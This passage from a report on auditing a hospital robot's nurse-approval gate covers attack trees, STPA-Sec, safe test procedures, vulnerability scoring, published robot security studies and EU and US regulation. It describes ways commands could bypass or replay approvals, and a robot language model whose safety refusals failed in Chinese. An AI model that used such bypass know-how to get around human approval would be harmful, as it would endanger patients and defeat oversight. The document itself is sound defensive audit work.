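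The inventory should include phone and tablet apps. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li et al., 2025) found that the Unitree Go2's phone app would forward movement commands from any other app on the same phone. If the robot's app on the nurse's tablet had this weakness, every other app on the tablet would be a possible entry point.

The engineers then draw the path graph used earlier to check complete mediation. They mark each connection as seen in recorded traffic, found in the settings, or known only from the vendor's documents. A connection that carried no traffic during the recording stays on the graph until a test shows that the receiver rejects commands sent over it.

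### An attack tree for one drawer

To build the threat model, the auditors can go through the graph with a checklist such as STRIDE. Gleirscher and colleagues list its six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.

An attack tree then shows how separate weaknesses combine. The unwanted event is at the top, and each level below gives the conditions that would cause it. This tree develops one branch for the hospital robot:

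- **The drawer opens without a valid approval**, if any of these happens:
  - A command reaches the lock without passing through the gate.
  - Someone replaces the gate or changes its settings.
  - The gate accepts an approval it has already used, which requires all of these:
    - Someone has a copy of the approval.
    - The copy reaches the gate before the approval expires.
    - The gate has no record of the approval's number, because it never stored the number or because a restart restored an older list.

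If the tree requires all the conditions, the engineers can close the branch by preventing any one of them, but if any one condition is enough, they have to prevent them all. The auditors can also use the branch to design two tests, one that repeats an approval immediately and one that repeats it after a restart.

An attack tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that such an analysis is only as good as the analyst, and add that trees depend on assumptions, which somebody has to check afterwards.

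### A control loop for the same drawer

*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) applies systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to surgical robots. STPA starts with the robot's control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process based on feedback and an internal model of the process's current state.

For the drawer, the gate is the controller in this sense, and the lock is the process it controls. The command is "release drawer 2", and a sensor reports whether the drawer is shut. The gate's internal model includes the time, the robot's position and the approvals it has already used.

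The security version, STPA-Sec, follows the same steps but identifies vulnerabilities where STPA identifies hazards, as *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) explains. Analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe, listed in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022). Applied to the drawer, they are:

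| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The gate releases the lock without a valid approval |
| Not given when it should be | The nurse approves an urgent antibiotic and the drawer stays shut |
| Too early or too late | The gate releases the lock before the robot has parked |
| Too long or too short | The lock stays open after the arm has taken the box |

The analysts turn each example into a constraint, such as "the lock must close within ten seconds of the arm withdrawing", and look for ways to violate it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides the causes of violations into two groups. In one, the controller issues an unsafe command, perhaps because somebody has set the gate's clock back. In the other, the process doesn't receive the command or carry it out properly. For example, another program might block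 the gate's message telling the lock to close.

The last row of the table shows what STPA-Sec can add. If the drawer stays open after a genuine approval, a visitor can take a second box. The attack tree above would miss this because it starts from a drawer that opens without approval. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, STPA makes it easier to identify hazards that arise when every function works and the system meets its requirements.

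An analyst who draws only the loop between the gate and the lock could still overlook the maintenance page. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) presents STPA-Sec as a broad method that also covers social, operational and managerial factors. But auditors can't use STPA-Sec to examine a connection that nobody has listed, so they need the path graph whichever method they choose.

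### Design and code review

Reviewers read all of the gate's short program, along with its settings, the middleware's permission files and the code that checks updates. The planner's software is much larger, so there they can concentrate on the parts that send commands, change settings or install programs.

Reading the code can reveal conditions that testers rarely encounter, such as a factory mode that skips confirmation. It can also produce false alarms. In the exoskeleton's app, the researchers found a number conversion that might reverse a motor setting, but they didn't confirm this on the machine. For each flaw, the audit report should state whether the reviewers inferred it from the design, found it in the code or demonstrated it on the robot.

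Safety engineers should take part in the review, because a security measure can create a hazard. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a framework in which safety and security teams work separately but meet at agreed points to exchange information and settle conflicts. On the ward, the two teams might agree to provide a mechanical key so that nurses can still reach emergency drugs if the gate crashes and leaves the drawer locked.

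### Testing without hurting anyone

If a test bypasses the confirmation gate, the arm may move without warning. The auditors should begin in simulation, continue on the real robot with no power to the motors, and allow movement only for tests that need it.

**Simulation.** In an early example, *alurity, a toolbox for robot cybersecurity* (2020), Mayoral-Vilches, Abad-Fernández and colleagues tested Universal Robots arms by running the controller's software on an ordinary computer connected to a simulated network, ignoring the arm's mechanics. They used the real robot only for attacks that needed physical access. Similarly, the hospital's auditors can crash the simulated gate repeatedly without risk. But a simulation can't reveal a wire that the engineers forgot to include in it.

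The auditors next use the real computers and network, with the motor supply physically disconnected and the arm supported. Switching the motors off in software isn't enough, because the test may turn them back on. An instrument records any command that reaches the motor drives, and a lamp can replace the cabinet's lock. Some controllers won't run without signals from the motors, so the auditors may have to simulate those signals.

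**Restricted motion.** The auditors run the remaining tests in a closed room with an empty cabinet and dummy boxes, using the lowest practical speed and force. One person holds a stop button and has no other task. The button cuts motor power through its own wiring, and the auditors check that it works before every session. If they are testing the robot's safety controller, the button must not depend on that controller.

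A fence keeps people out of the exclusion zone. Gleirscher and colleagues distinguish safeguards that need no control equipment, such as a fence, from those that do, such as an interlock, in their table of safeguards. This matters here because a software fault cannot open a fence.

The size of the zone should depend on the highest speed the hardware can reach, because a test might remove the software's speed limit. Suppose the base can reach 1.5 metres per second, the person needs one second to press the button, and the robot takes another half second to stop. The robot could travel up to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 metres in that time. If its arm reaches another 0.8 metres, the fence has to be more than three metres from the robot.

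After the tests, the auditors reinstall the robot's software from a trusted copy and replace every password and key they used. Otherwise the robot could return to the ward with an auditor's test account still on it.

### The tests of the confirmation step

The table lists the main checks for the hospital robot. Auditors run each check in simulation first, and on the robot only with the precautions above.

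| Property | Test condition | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | A valid approval for drawer 2 | Drawer 2 opens once and the others stay shut | Gate log, lock sensors, video |
| Approval required | A request that nobody answers | The drawer stays shut and the request expires | Gate log, lock sensors |
| Expiry | An approval that arrives after its time limit | The gate refuses it and asks again | Gate and reference clock times |
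| Exact action | A command that differs from the approval in one field, repeated for every field | The gate refuses each one | Both records and the reason for refusal |
| Unaltered approval | A record changed after the nurse signed it | The signature check fails | Original and altered records |
| Single use | The same approval twice, then again after a restart | One opening in total | List of used numbers before and after |
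| Complete mediation | A harmless test command from each entry point, without approval | The arm and lock do not move | Network recording, motor current, lock sensors |
| Lost connection | Wi-Fi fails before the approval, and in another run after it | The drawer stays shut in the first run; the arm ends the movement as designed in the second | Video with times, gate log |
| Restart | The robot restarts, and in another run only the gate does | No protected movement until the gate is ready | Start-up log, motor current |
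| Update | An altered release, an unsigned one and an outdated one | The robot refuses all three | Installed version, read with a separate device |
| Stop | Someone presses stop while a request is waiting | The robot stops at once and stays stopped after release | Time from button press to standstill |
| Accurate log | A full day of mixed tests | Every measured opening matches one approval and one log entry | Independent sensor record beside the gate log |

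The auditors test normal operation first because a robot that refuses every command would pass most of the other tests. Each later test should change only one thing. If an expired approval also has a faulty signature, the gate may refuse it because of the signature, and the auditors learn nothing about expiry. They therefore record the reason for every refusal.

To test complete mediation, the auditors need accounts with the normal permissions for each entry point, because a login should never replace the nurse's approval. They should also try the entry points without logging in, as a separate test of access control.

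One trial is usually enough to check whether the gate compares the drawer number, but faults that depend on timing need many more. If 100 restarts produce no unapproved movement, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the same 95% bound as for the Reachy Mini tests. A robot that restarts every night could then fail up to eleven times a year. Making the drives wait for a signal from the gate may be better than running thousands of restarts.

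To compare the logs, the auditors need sensors that the robot can't alter, such as a switch on each drawer connected to a separate recorder. Suppose the recorder counts 41 openings and the confirmation gate's log contains 40. The auditors then have to find out whether the extra opening was a nurse using the mechanical key or a command that bypassed the gate.

### Severity and physical harm

A CVSS score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much it harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The formula in version 3.0 has no term for injury.

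*Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a device that connects a car's internal network to a phone. An attacker might use the device to crash the car, yet the flaw's severity score is only 7.6. It rises to 8.8 if the analyst records that the harm spreads beyond the device.

They proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), which adds a safety value *H* to the impact formula. *H* is 0 if there is no physical danger or the danger is unknown, 0.15 if the flaw could damage the surroundings, and 0.35 if it could harm people. In the simplest case, where the harm stays within the vulnerable component, this adds

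6.42 × 1.2 × *H*

points, up to the maximum score of 10. Possible damage to the surroundings therefore adds about 1.2 points, and possible injury about 2.7.

RVSS gives physical access to a robot in a public place the same weight as access from a neighbouring network. CVSS rates an attack that requires touching the machine as much harder than one over a network, which is reasonable for a server in a locked room. RVSS also raises the score of flaws that have been public for a long time.

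| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization on a small educational robot | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Command injection on a telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10 |
| Memory error in a Universal Robots network service | 10 | 10 |
| Program that never quits in ROS 2 communication software | 0 | 5.9 |

The educational robot scores lower because an attacker needs to be nearby and the robot can do little damage.

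Suppose anyone on the ward's network could open the medicine cabinet through the maintenance page without a login. If the flaw affects only the integrity of commands, it scores 6.5 under CVSS 3.0, the same score that Akingbola and colleagues gave the Reachy Mini's settings page. RVSS also includes possible harm to patients, which raises the score to 9.2 and the rating from "medium" to "critical".

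The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the scores don't show how much more dangerous a flaw rated 9.2 is than one rated 6.5. Their criticism is also of CVSS 3.0. Version 4.0 lets analysts record a threat to human safety, but this is optional and isn't part of the base score that advisories usually quote. RVSS doesn't seem to have become routine even among its creators, since several of them co-wrote the consumer-robot study, which used CVSS 3.1.

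The hospital can use either system if the report also states which protected action the flaw permits, who could exploit it, and whether anyone would notice. A flaw that opens the opioid drawer without leaving a log entry should come before one that stops the robot in a corridor, even if the two have the same score.

### Repair and retest

The developers fix the cause of a failed test, and someone else repeats that test. The auditors then run the whole test table again, because a repair can break something that worked before. They should also try variations of the original test. Unitree's Wi-Fi setup needed a second repair after Laflamme found another way to exploit it.

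A retest is more convincing if it repeats the original conditions exactly. The alurity toolbox let researchers save a test network and a series of commands in a file, so a colleague could reproduce a flaw without rebuilding the setup. The hospital's auditors could keep similar files and run them after every update. These files contain working attacks, so the hospital has to protect them.

Some vendors won't cooperate. The exoskeleton's maker told the researchers that it wasn't accepting vulnerability reports. The hospital can then isolate the robot, switch off the affected feature or stop using the robot. If the hospital accepts the risk instead, the report should name who made that decision and when it will be reviewed.

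### How published assessments compare

The published assessments differ mainly in whether the researchers tested a robot or scored its documents, and in how much of the robot they covered.

The Go2 study covered the most parts of a single robot. Huang, Li and colleagues recorded radio traffic, examined the phone app, tested the cloud service and connected equipment to the robot's hardware ports. They found ten vulnerabilities, which they call the "Ten Sins", in three layers:

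- **Sensors and control (five):** a shared encryption key, a predictable first message during setup, exposed Wi-Fi credentials, a missing check on the server's identity, and a default password for remote login.
- **Core components (four):** a language model with inconsistent safety rules, the phone app's forwarding of commands, weak proof of ownership when registering a robot, and a way to remove the rightful owner's registration.
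- **External connections (one):** unprotected access to the robot's firmware through a hardware port.

Only one of the ten concerned the language model. The model refused inappropriate requests in English but answered similar ones in Chinese with insults and role-play. The researchers warn that this inconsistency could lead to unsafe movement, but their example involves only speech.

The study covers one model of robot and gives no severity scores. Its overview describes the fifth flaw as an unsafe Wi-Fi configuration, but the detailed account describes it as the default login password, so an engineer who read only the overview might fix the wrong thing. The researchers also planned to test the sensors and low-level motor control, but they report no results for these tests. A hospital's audit report should list the tests that the robot passed, so that readers can tell which components were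 found sound and which were not tested.

In August 2025, Surve and colleagues compiled 39 attacks and 35 defences from published research, in seven layers from hardware to conversation with people. They then scored three humanoids: Agility Robotics' Digit at 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU at 48.9% and SoftBank's Pepper at 39.9%.

The method, called RISK-MAP, multiplies each attack's likelihood by its impact to get a weight *w*, and leaves out attacks that don't apply to the robot. It then estimates the share *c* of each attack that the robot's defences prevent. If two defences each stop half of an attack, their combined coverage is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. The final score is the weighted average:

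score = 100 × Σ(*w* × *c*) ÷ Σ*w*

The calculation is valid only if the defences work independently, which they don't if one administrator password can switch off both. An average can hide a completely open path to the motors, just as the 83% coverage figure can.

Surve and colleagues scored the robots from public datasheets and official documents, without testing them. They varied the inputs by up to 25% in 1,000 simulations, and the scores changed by only about three or four percentage points. This shows that small errors in the estimates have little effect, but the simulations didn't check whether the documents describe the robots correctly. They also caution that a simpler robot can score higher because it has fewer features to attack, so the percentages aren't a definitive ranking.

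Reviewing documents can still be useful. The assessment identified unauthorized access to the G1 EDU's programming interfaces as a weakness a year before Laflamme publicly disclosed the robot's unauthenticated bridge. A hospital could use a similar review to decide what to test first.

The study of three consumer robots used real machines. The AI tool received only each product's name and access to the robot. It then searched for interfaces, tested them and helped build demonstrations under human supervision. It found 38 vulnerabilities: 9 in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by one of the researchers, lists 16 of these as critical, 14 as high severity, 6 as medium and 2 as low.

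The researchers put the total time with the tool at about 7 hours, compared with an estimated 33 for human experts. They didn't measure either figure in a controlled experiment, and several of them work for the company that makes the tool. An independent human team also assessed the exoskeleton in about 5 hours and got similar results. The tool probably saves time, but this study can't show how much.

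The strength of the evidence varies between findings. On the window cleaner, the tool successfully sent 16 commands without authentication, including some that controlled the motors. For the exoskeleton, the paper's count of 177 commands comes from the app's code. IOActive describes all 177 as executable without authentication, a stronger claim than the paper's reported tests support. Two of the exoskeleton's vulnerabilities had no working demonstration, and a leak in the window cleaner's cloud service appeared only once.

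The older alurity work shows how much a sustained effort can find. Before the researchers tested Universal Robots' arms, five vulnerabilities were public, and afterwards there were more than 80. A low count of known flaws may therefore only mean that few people have looked.

| Assessment | Method | Coverage | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025 | Hands-on tests and app analysis | One four-legged robot, with its app and cloud service | 10 vulnerabilities | No severity scores; some planned tests without reported results |
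| Surve and colleagues, 2025 | Scoring from public documents | Three humanoids, seven layers | 39.9% to 79.5% | No tests on the robots |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026 | AI-assisted tests with human supervision | Three consumer robots and some cloud services | 38 vulnerabilities | Researchers assessed their own tool; time not measured under controlled conditions |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2020 | Simulated, emulated and real equipment | Industrial arms, including Universal Robots and ABB | Over 80 public flaws in Universal Robots' arms, up from 5 | Arm mechanics left out of the simulation |

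None of the three recent assessments reports a test of a confirmation step. They give a hospital good reason to suspect weaknesses in the interfaces around its own confirmation step, but the hospital will have to run the tests listed in the approval table.

### What a clean audit can support

If the hospital robot passes every test, the auditors can state that this version, with these settings and on this network, refused every unapproved command they tried, and that every command path they mapped passes through the confirmation gate. They can't rule out a path they failed to find, or promise that the robot would withstand an attacker with more time or better access. The report should state how many days the auditors worked, what access they had, and what they didn't test.

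Searching public databases can't replace the audit. The consumer-robot study reported 38 vulnerabilities but deliberately did not request CVE numbers for any of them, so a hospital that searched only by CVE number would miss them.

The result also applies only until the robot changes. After a small change, engineers usually need to repeat only some of the tests, provided they first check whether the change adds a path to the map.

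| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt that cannot alter the gate | Model tests and a check of the text the nurse sees |
| New app, accessory or cloud connection | Inventory, map, threat model and tests at the new entry point |
| Update to the gate, middleware, motion program or controller | Review of the changed code and the whole test table |
| New program or settings in the safety controller | Tests of the stops, speed limits, enabling device and any locks it controls |
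| New ward, network or cabinet | Map, lost-connection tests and a trial of every drawer |
| Suspected break-in or stolen signing key | Clean installation, new credentials and a full audit |

The hospital should also repeat the audit at fixed intervals, even where no law or standard requires it. Since the last audit, someone may have connected a device without telling the engineers, or researchers may have found a flaw in software that hasn't changed.

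## What standards and laws require

The hospital may have to pay for the audit itself, because few rules require a manufacturer to let an outsider examine its robot. Most rules require the manufacturer to build in certain protections or assess the robot's risks, and it can do both without having anyone try to break into the robot.

| Rule | What it reaches | What it requires | Outside check | Applies from |
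|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots: controller, stops, mode selection, enabling devices | Design properties, risk assessment, tests of protective functions | None unless a buyer asks | Voluntary |
| IEC 62443 | Networks, controllers and the vendor's development process | Design properties, risk assessment, security tests | None unless a buyer asks | Voluntary |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Control systems, connections and safety-critical software | Design properties, risk assessment | Only for some machinery | 20 January 2027 |
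| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The whole digital product, including updates | Design properties, risk assessment, regular tests, reports of attacks | Usually none | Reporting: 11 September 2026; the rest: 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | High-risk AI systems | Human oversight, resistance to attack | Depends on the product | For machinery, through separate rules due by 2 August 2028 |
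| US FCC restrictions | New foreign-made mobile robots | Production in the US, or an exemption | Government approval for an exemption | 28 July 2026 |

The two standards become binding only through a law or a contract. Under EU law, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal), authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

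### ISO 10218:2025 and factory robots

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including its guards and tools. The standard sets requirements for emergency stops, mode selection and enabling devices, which engineers verify by inspection, measurement and practical tests. It therefore covers hardware forms of confirmation, but not a nurse's approval of one drawer.

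The 2025 edition requires the manufacturer to assess whether a cyberattack could create a hazard and, if so, to protect the robot against it. An attack that removes the arm's speed limit clearly qualifies, but one that opens the opioid drawer might not, because it wouldn't hurt anyone near the robot.

ISO 10218 probably doesn't cover the hospital robot, because it excludes medical uses and service robots that the public can approach. But the robot's arm may be an industrial model, and the hospital can ask whether the arm complies.

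### IEC 62443: zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Engineers divide a system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and identify the conduits, which are the connections between zones. After a risk assessment, they give each zone and conduit a target security level:

- **Level 1** protects against accidental or casual misuse.
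- **Level 2** protects against deliberate attacks with simple methods and few resources.
- **Level 3** protects against sophisticated attacks by people who know control systems and have moderate resources.
- **Level 4** protects against similar attacks by people with extensive resources.

The hospital robot might have these zones. The levels are only an illustration, because the standard leaves the choice to the risk assessment.

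| Zone | Contents | Target level | What its conduits should carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Gate's computer and drawer locks | 3 | Signed approvals in, lock commands out |
| Safety | Safety controller, stop button, torque cut-off | 3 | Status information out, nothing in |
| Motion | Planner, motion program, controller | 2 | Delivery requests in, proposed actions out to the gate |
| Ward | Tablets and the nurses' station | 2 | Requests and approvals |
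| Vendor | Fleet manager and update service | 3 | Signed jobs and signed releases |

The standard distinguishes between the target level, the level a product can reach, and the level it achieves once installed. A gate's computer that can reach level 3 achieves a much lower level if the installer leaves its default password in place.

IEC 62443-3-3, the part of the family on whole systems, requires a level 4 system to support dual approval. This closely resembles a confirmation step, because two people must agree to an action that could have a serious effect. The standard advises against using dual approval where people need an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown. From level 3 up, a system must also let a supervisor temporarily override a user's permissions. The hospital should make sure this override can't open the opioid drawer.

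A high security level doesn't guarantee complete mediation. The conduit from the maintenance page could meet level 3 and still carry a movement command that no nurse has approved. The zone diagram can help the engineers find such a conduit, but they still have to route its commands through the gate.

IEC 62443-4-1, which covers how vendors develop products, requires penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and some independence between the testers and the developers. A vendor can pay a certification company to check that it follows the standard. The tests cover the product as sold, so they won't catch mistakes the hospital's engineers make when they connect it to the ward.

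### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that there is no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two.

The Regulation keeps an old provision that is the closest it has to a confirmation step. A machine may start, or restart after a stop, only when somebody deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. But a machine in automatic mode may start without that action if no hazard results, so the provision doesn't require the nurse's approval for a delivery.

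Two sections on security are stricter than before. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device, directly or remotely, doesn't lead to a hazardous situation, as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. Manufacturers must also identify the software and data that are critical to compliance and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). The machine must collect evidence of changes to that software. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

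If a stranger could use the hospital robot's maintenance page to swing the arm into a patient, the robot would probably breach both sections. If the vendor relies on the nurse's approval to prevent injury, the confirmation gate is safety-critical software and the sections protect it. If the vendor treats the approval only as a way to control medicine stocks, the sections may not protect the gate. The hospital should ask the vendor which applies before buying the robot.

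Neither section prescribes a penetration test. For most machines, the manufacturer declares compliance itself. The Regulation's Annex I lists riskier categories in two parts. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, must always assess products in Part A. Part A includes machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform a safety function. Products in Part B need outside assessment only if harmonised standards don't cover the requirements or the manufacturer hasn't fully applied those standards. A delivery robot with a conventional safety circuit would probably fall into neither part, even if a language model plans its actions.

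CECIMO, which represents Europe's machine-tool makers, and other industry associations asked to delay the security provisions until 11 December 2027, so that they would start together with the Cyber Resilience Act (*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, 2026). In April 2026 the European Commission replied that it foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). An amendment in July changed other parts of the Regulation but did not change the starting date.

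The Regulation was originally due to apply from 14 January, but IBF Solutions lists a correction to 20 January. Some pages still give the original date, including Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026), published in October.

EN 50742, the standard that explains how to meet the two security sections, is late. According to the Commission's minutes, the standards bodies planned to publish it in October 2026 and hoped to have it listed in the Official Journal before January. Until the EU lists it, following the standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

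### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It also covers a vendor's cloud service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, so it would probably cover the hospital robot's fleet manager. It excludes medical devices because they have their own law.

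Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must base each product's design on a cybersecurity risk assessment. A new product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities and must be secure in its default settings. It must also control access, limit its exposed interfaces, and protect commands, programs and settings against unauthorised changes.

These requirements address many of the flaws described in earlier sections, such as the unauthenticated administration page on the Vision 60 and the shared passwords on MiR's safety controllers. But the requirements don't call for a person to approve anything, so a good login on the maintenance page could be enough to comply.

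The Act requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely and handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Manufacturers must also apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. The Act doesn't specify the kind of test, and manufacturers can assess their own compliance for products outside its lists of important and critical categories.

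The reporting duties already apply. They took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced, and they include products sold before that date. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its robot, it has to send:

1. an early warning within 24 hours
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available

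Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due within a month of the second. The manufacturer must send the reports to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also tell affected users.

These duties don't apply to a flaw that a researcher has demonstrated in a laboratory but nobody has exploited. Most published robot flaws are of this kind, so the new reports may reveal little about how many robots are vulnerable. They could eventually show whether criminals attack robots, which no official record has yet confirmed.

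### AI Act Articles 14 and 15

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but this rarely means a confirmation step. A robot with a stop button and an attentive supervisor could satisfy the article without asking anyone before it acts. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, however, the Act requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

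Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Rewriting the planner's prompt through a settings page would fit that description. A forged command sent straight to the motors fits it less clearly, because the AI system's output stays the same.

Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act will not apply directly to AI in machinery. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to a different section of the Act's Annex I, where most of the high-risk rules don't apply. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Act's own high-risk rules start on the same date for AI in products that remain in the first section, such as medical devices. A surgical robot could therefore come under Articles 14 and 15 directly, while a warehouse robot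 comes under the Machinery Regulation's equivalent requirements. The rules for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, start on 2 December 2027.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change because it leaves safety-critical AI in machinery without binding AI rules for two years. That is true, but most of the gap comes from the general postponement, because the rules for AI in products would not have started until August 2028 even if they still covered machinery. Removing machinery from those rules adds further delay only if the Commission finishes its new requirements late. It also makes the content of the requirements less certain, since the final version is not yet available.

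The new requirements may not apply to the hospital robot. AI in a product is high-risk only if both the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs third-party assessment. The planner may count as a safety component because its mistakes could endanger a patient. But if an ordinary circuit performs all the safety functions, the Machinery Regulation probably doesn't require third-party assessment of the robot.

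### The FCC's restrictions on foreign robots

In the US, most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission before anyone can import or sell them. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added "advanced robotic devices" produced abroad to its Covered List, which prevents them from receiving that authorization. In the determination behind the change, the government warns that attackers could manipulate networked robots or take them over remotely.

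The restriction nevertheless depends on where a company makes the robot and sets no technical requirement. An American-made robot can get authorization even with no login on its maintenance page, while a foreign-made robot needs the Department of War to decide that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, however good its confirmation gate is.

The category consists of mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines. The law firm Fenwick adds that it includes autonomous mobile robots, so the hospital robot would probably be covered if a company built it abroad. A factory arm bolted to the floor seems to be excluded.

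The FCC (2026) explained in a fact sheet issued the same day that the restriction applies to new models. Federal agencies may still buy the restricted robots. Shops may keep selling models that already have authorization, and owners may keep using their robots. The measure therefore does not address flaws in robots already in use.

The FCC's restrictions on foreign robots could make security flaws harder to fix if they stopped updates. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes an FCC notice that permits software and firmware updates for authorized robots until at least 1 January 2029. A hospital that expects to keep a foreign-made robot past that date should ask the vendor what will happen to updates.

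According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FCC's Covered List originally named particular companies in China or Russia, and the agency has only recently begun to restrict whole categories of equipment. These restrictions reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, who might install a hidden command path or yield to pressure from their governments. But an outsider who finds a command path left by accident can exploit it regardless of where the robot was made.

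### Does any rule require infrastructure testing?

Failure-First claims that no regulatory framework anywhere specifically requires infrastructure-layer security testing for AI-controlled robots. Read literally, the claim appears right for the rules above, since none of them requires this testing specifically for such robots. It is hard to confirm in full because it covers every country.

The law is also easy to misread because many general rules cover AI-controlled robots without mentioning them. Some of these rules will be hard for a manufacturer to satisfy without testing the infrastructure. The clearest example is the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires effective tests and reviews of a product's security. A vendor that tested only its model could hardly claim to have reviewed the whole product. But the vendor could choose a code review and an automated scan instead of a penetration test,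 and a regulator who objected would have to argue that these weren't effective.

Some rules elsewhere explicitly require testing a system by attacking it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires certain banks and other financial firms to undergo, at least every three years, a penetration test that imitates real attackers on live systems. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends in its guidance that medical device manufacturers submit penetration test reports when they apply to sell a device. This could cover a surgical robot, but the guidance isn't legally binding.

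The AI Act also explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only by developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and only of the model itself. Failure-First's broader complaint therefore has some merit, because a developer may have to red-team the model inside a robot while nobody has an equally explicit duty to red-team the robot's maintenance page.

Failure-First's forecast is weaker because it relies on one precedent. It predicts that specific rules will take about a decade because 3,362 days passed between an early paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, and a US framework that addressed them. The Cyber Resilience Act's general testing duty will apply 21 months after Failure-First first documented its attack.

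### Whether independent audits should be mandatory

A hospital can't easily check a vendor's claims because it lacks the source code. A vendor that assesses its own product has a commercial reason to stop looking for flaws early. Failure-First calls for mandatory penetration tests of every AI-controlled robot that works around people, covering its interfaces, message buses, logins and update channels.

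In a statement, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the industry's earlier request to postpone independent assessment of machine learning systems in safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, ETUC also argued that hazards from remote access have been known for years, and that companies unwilling to prepare by now wouldn't use extra time to do so. The industry associations later dropped their request about AI but kept the one about cybersecurity.

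Mandatory outside checks are possible, since road vehicles already undergo them. UN Regulation No 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a new model. An authority or its technical service checks how the manufacturer manages security and tests a sample vehicle. The European Commission is extending this to two- and three-wheeled vehicles and light four-wheeled ones, for new types from 11 December 2027 and existing types from 11 June 2029. A single test programme would be harder to write for robots because they vary more than cars.

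The industry's main objection is cost. Its associations estimate that complying with the Machinery Regulation's security provisions costs more than €1 million for each platform architecture, and that some manufacturers face a further €5 million. The associations chose these figures to support their request, and the figures cover all compliance work, not just an audit. Still, fixed costs fall hardest on small manufacturers. Spending €1 million adds €100 to the price of each robot if a company sells 10,000, but €20,000 if it sells 50.

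The associations also object to having to prove the same thing under both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. One audit report could serve both laws if regulators agreed on its contents. Similarly, the Commission already lets manufacturers of machines with an older certificate get a supplementary one that covers only the new security or AI requirements.

Confidentiality is a reasonable concern because an audit report may contain source code and working attacks. A regulator's database of hundreds of such reports would be a valuable target. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting system faces the same problem. Under rules that the European Commission has drawn up, the national team that first receives a report may delay sharing it with other teams if the nature of the information justifies it, if one of those teams can't keep it confidential, or if the reporting platform has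 been compromised. For audits, the hospital could receive the scope, results and remaining risks, while the vendor and auditor keep the attack files.

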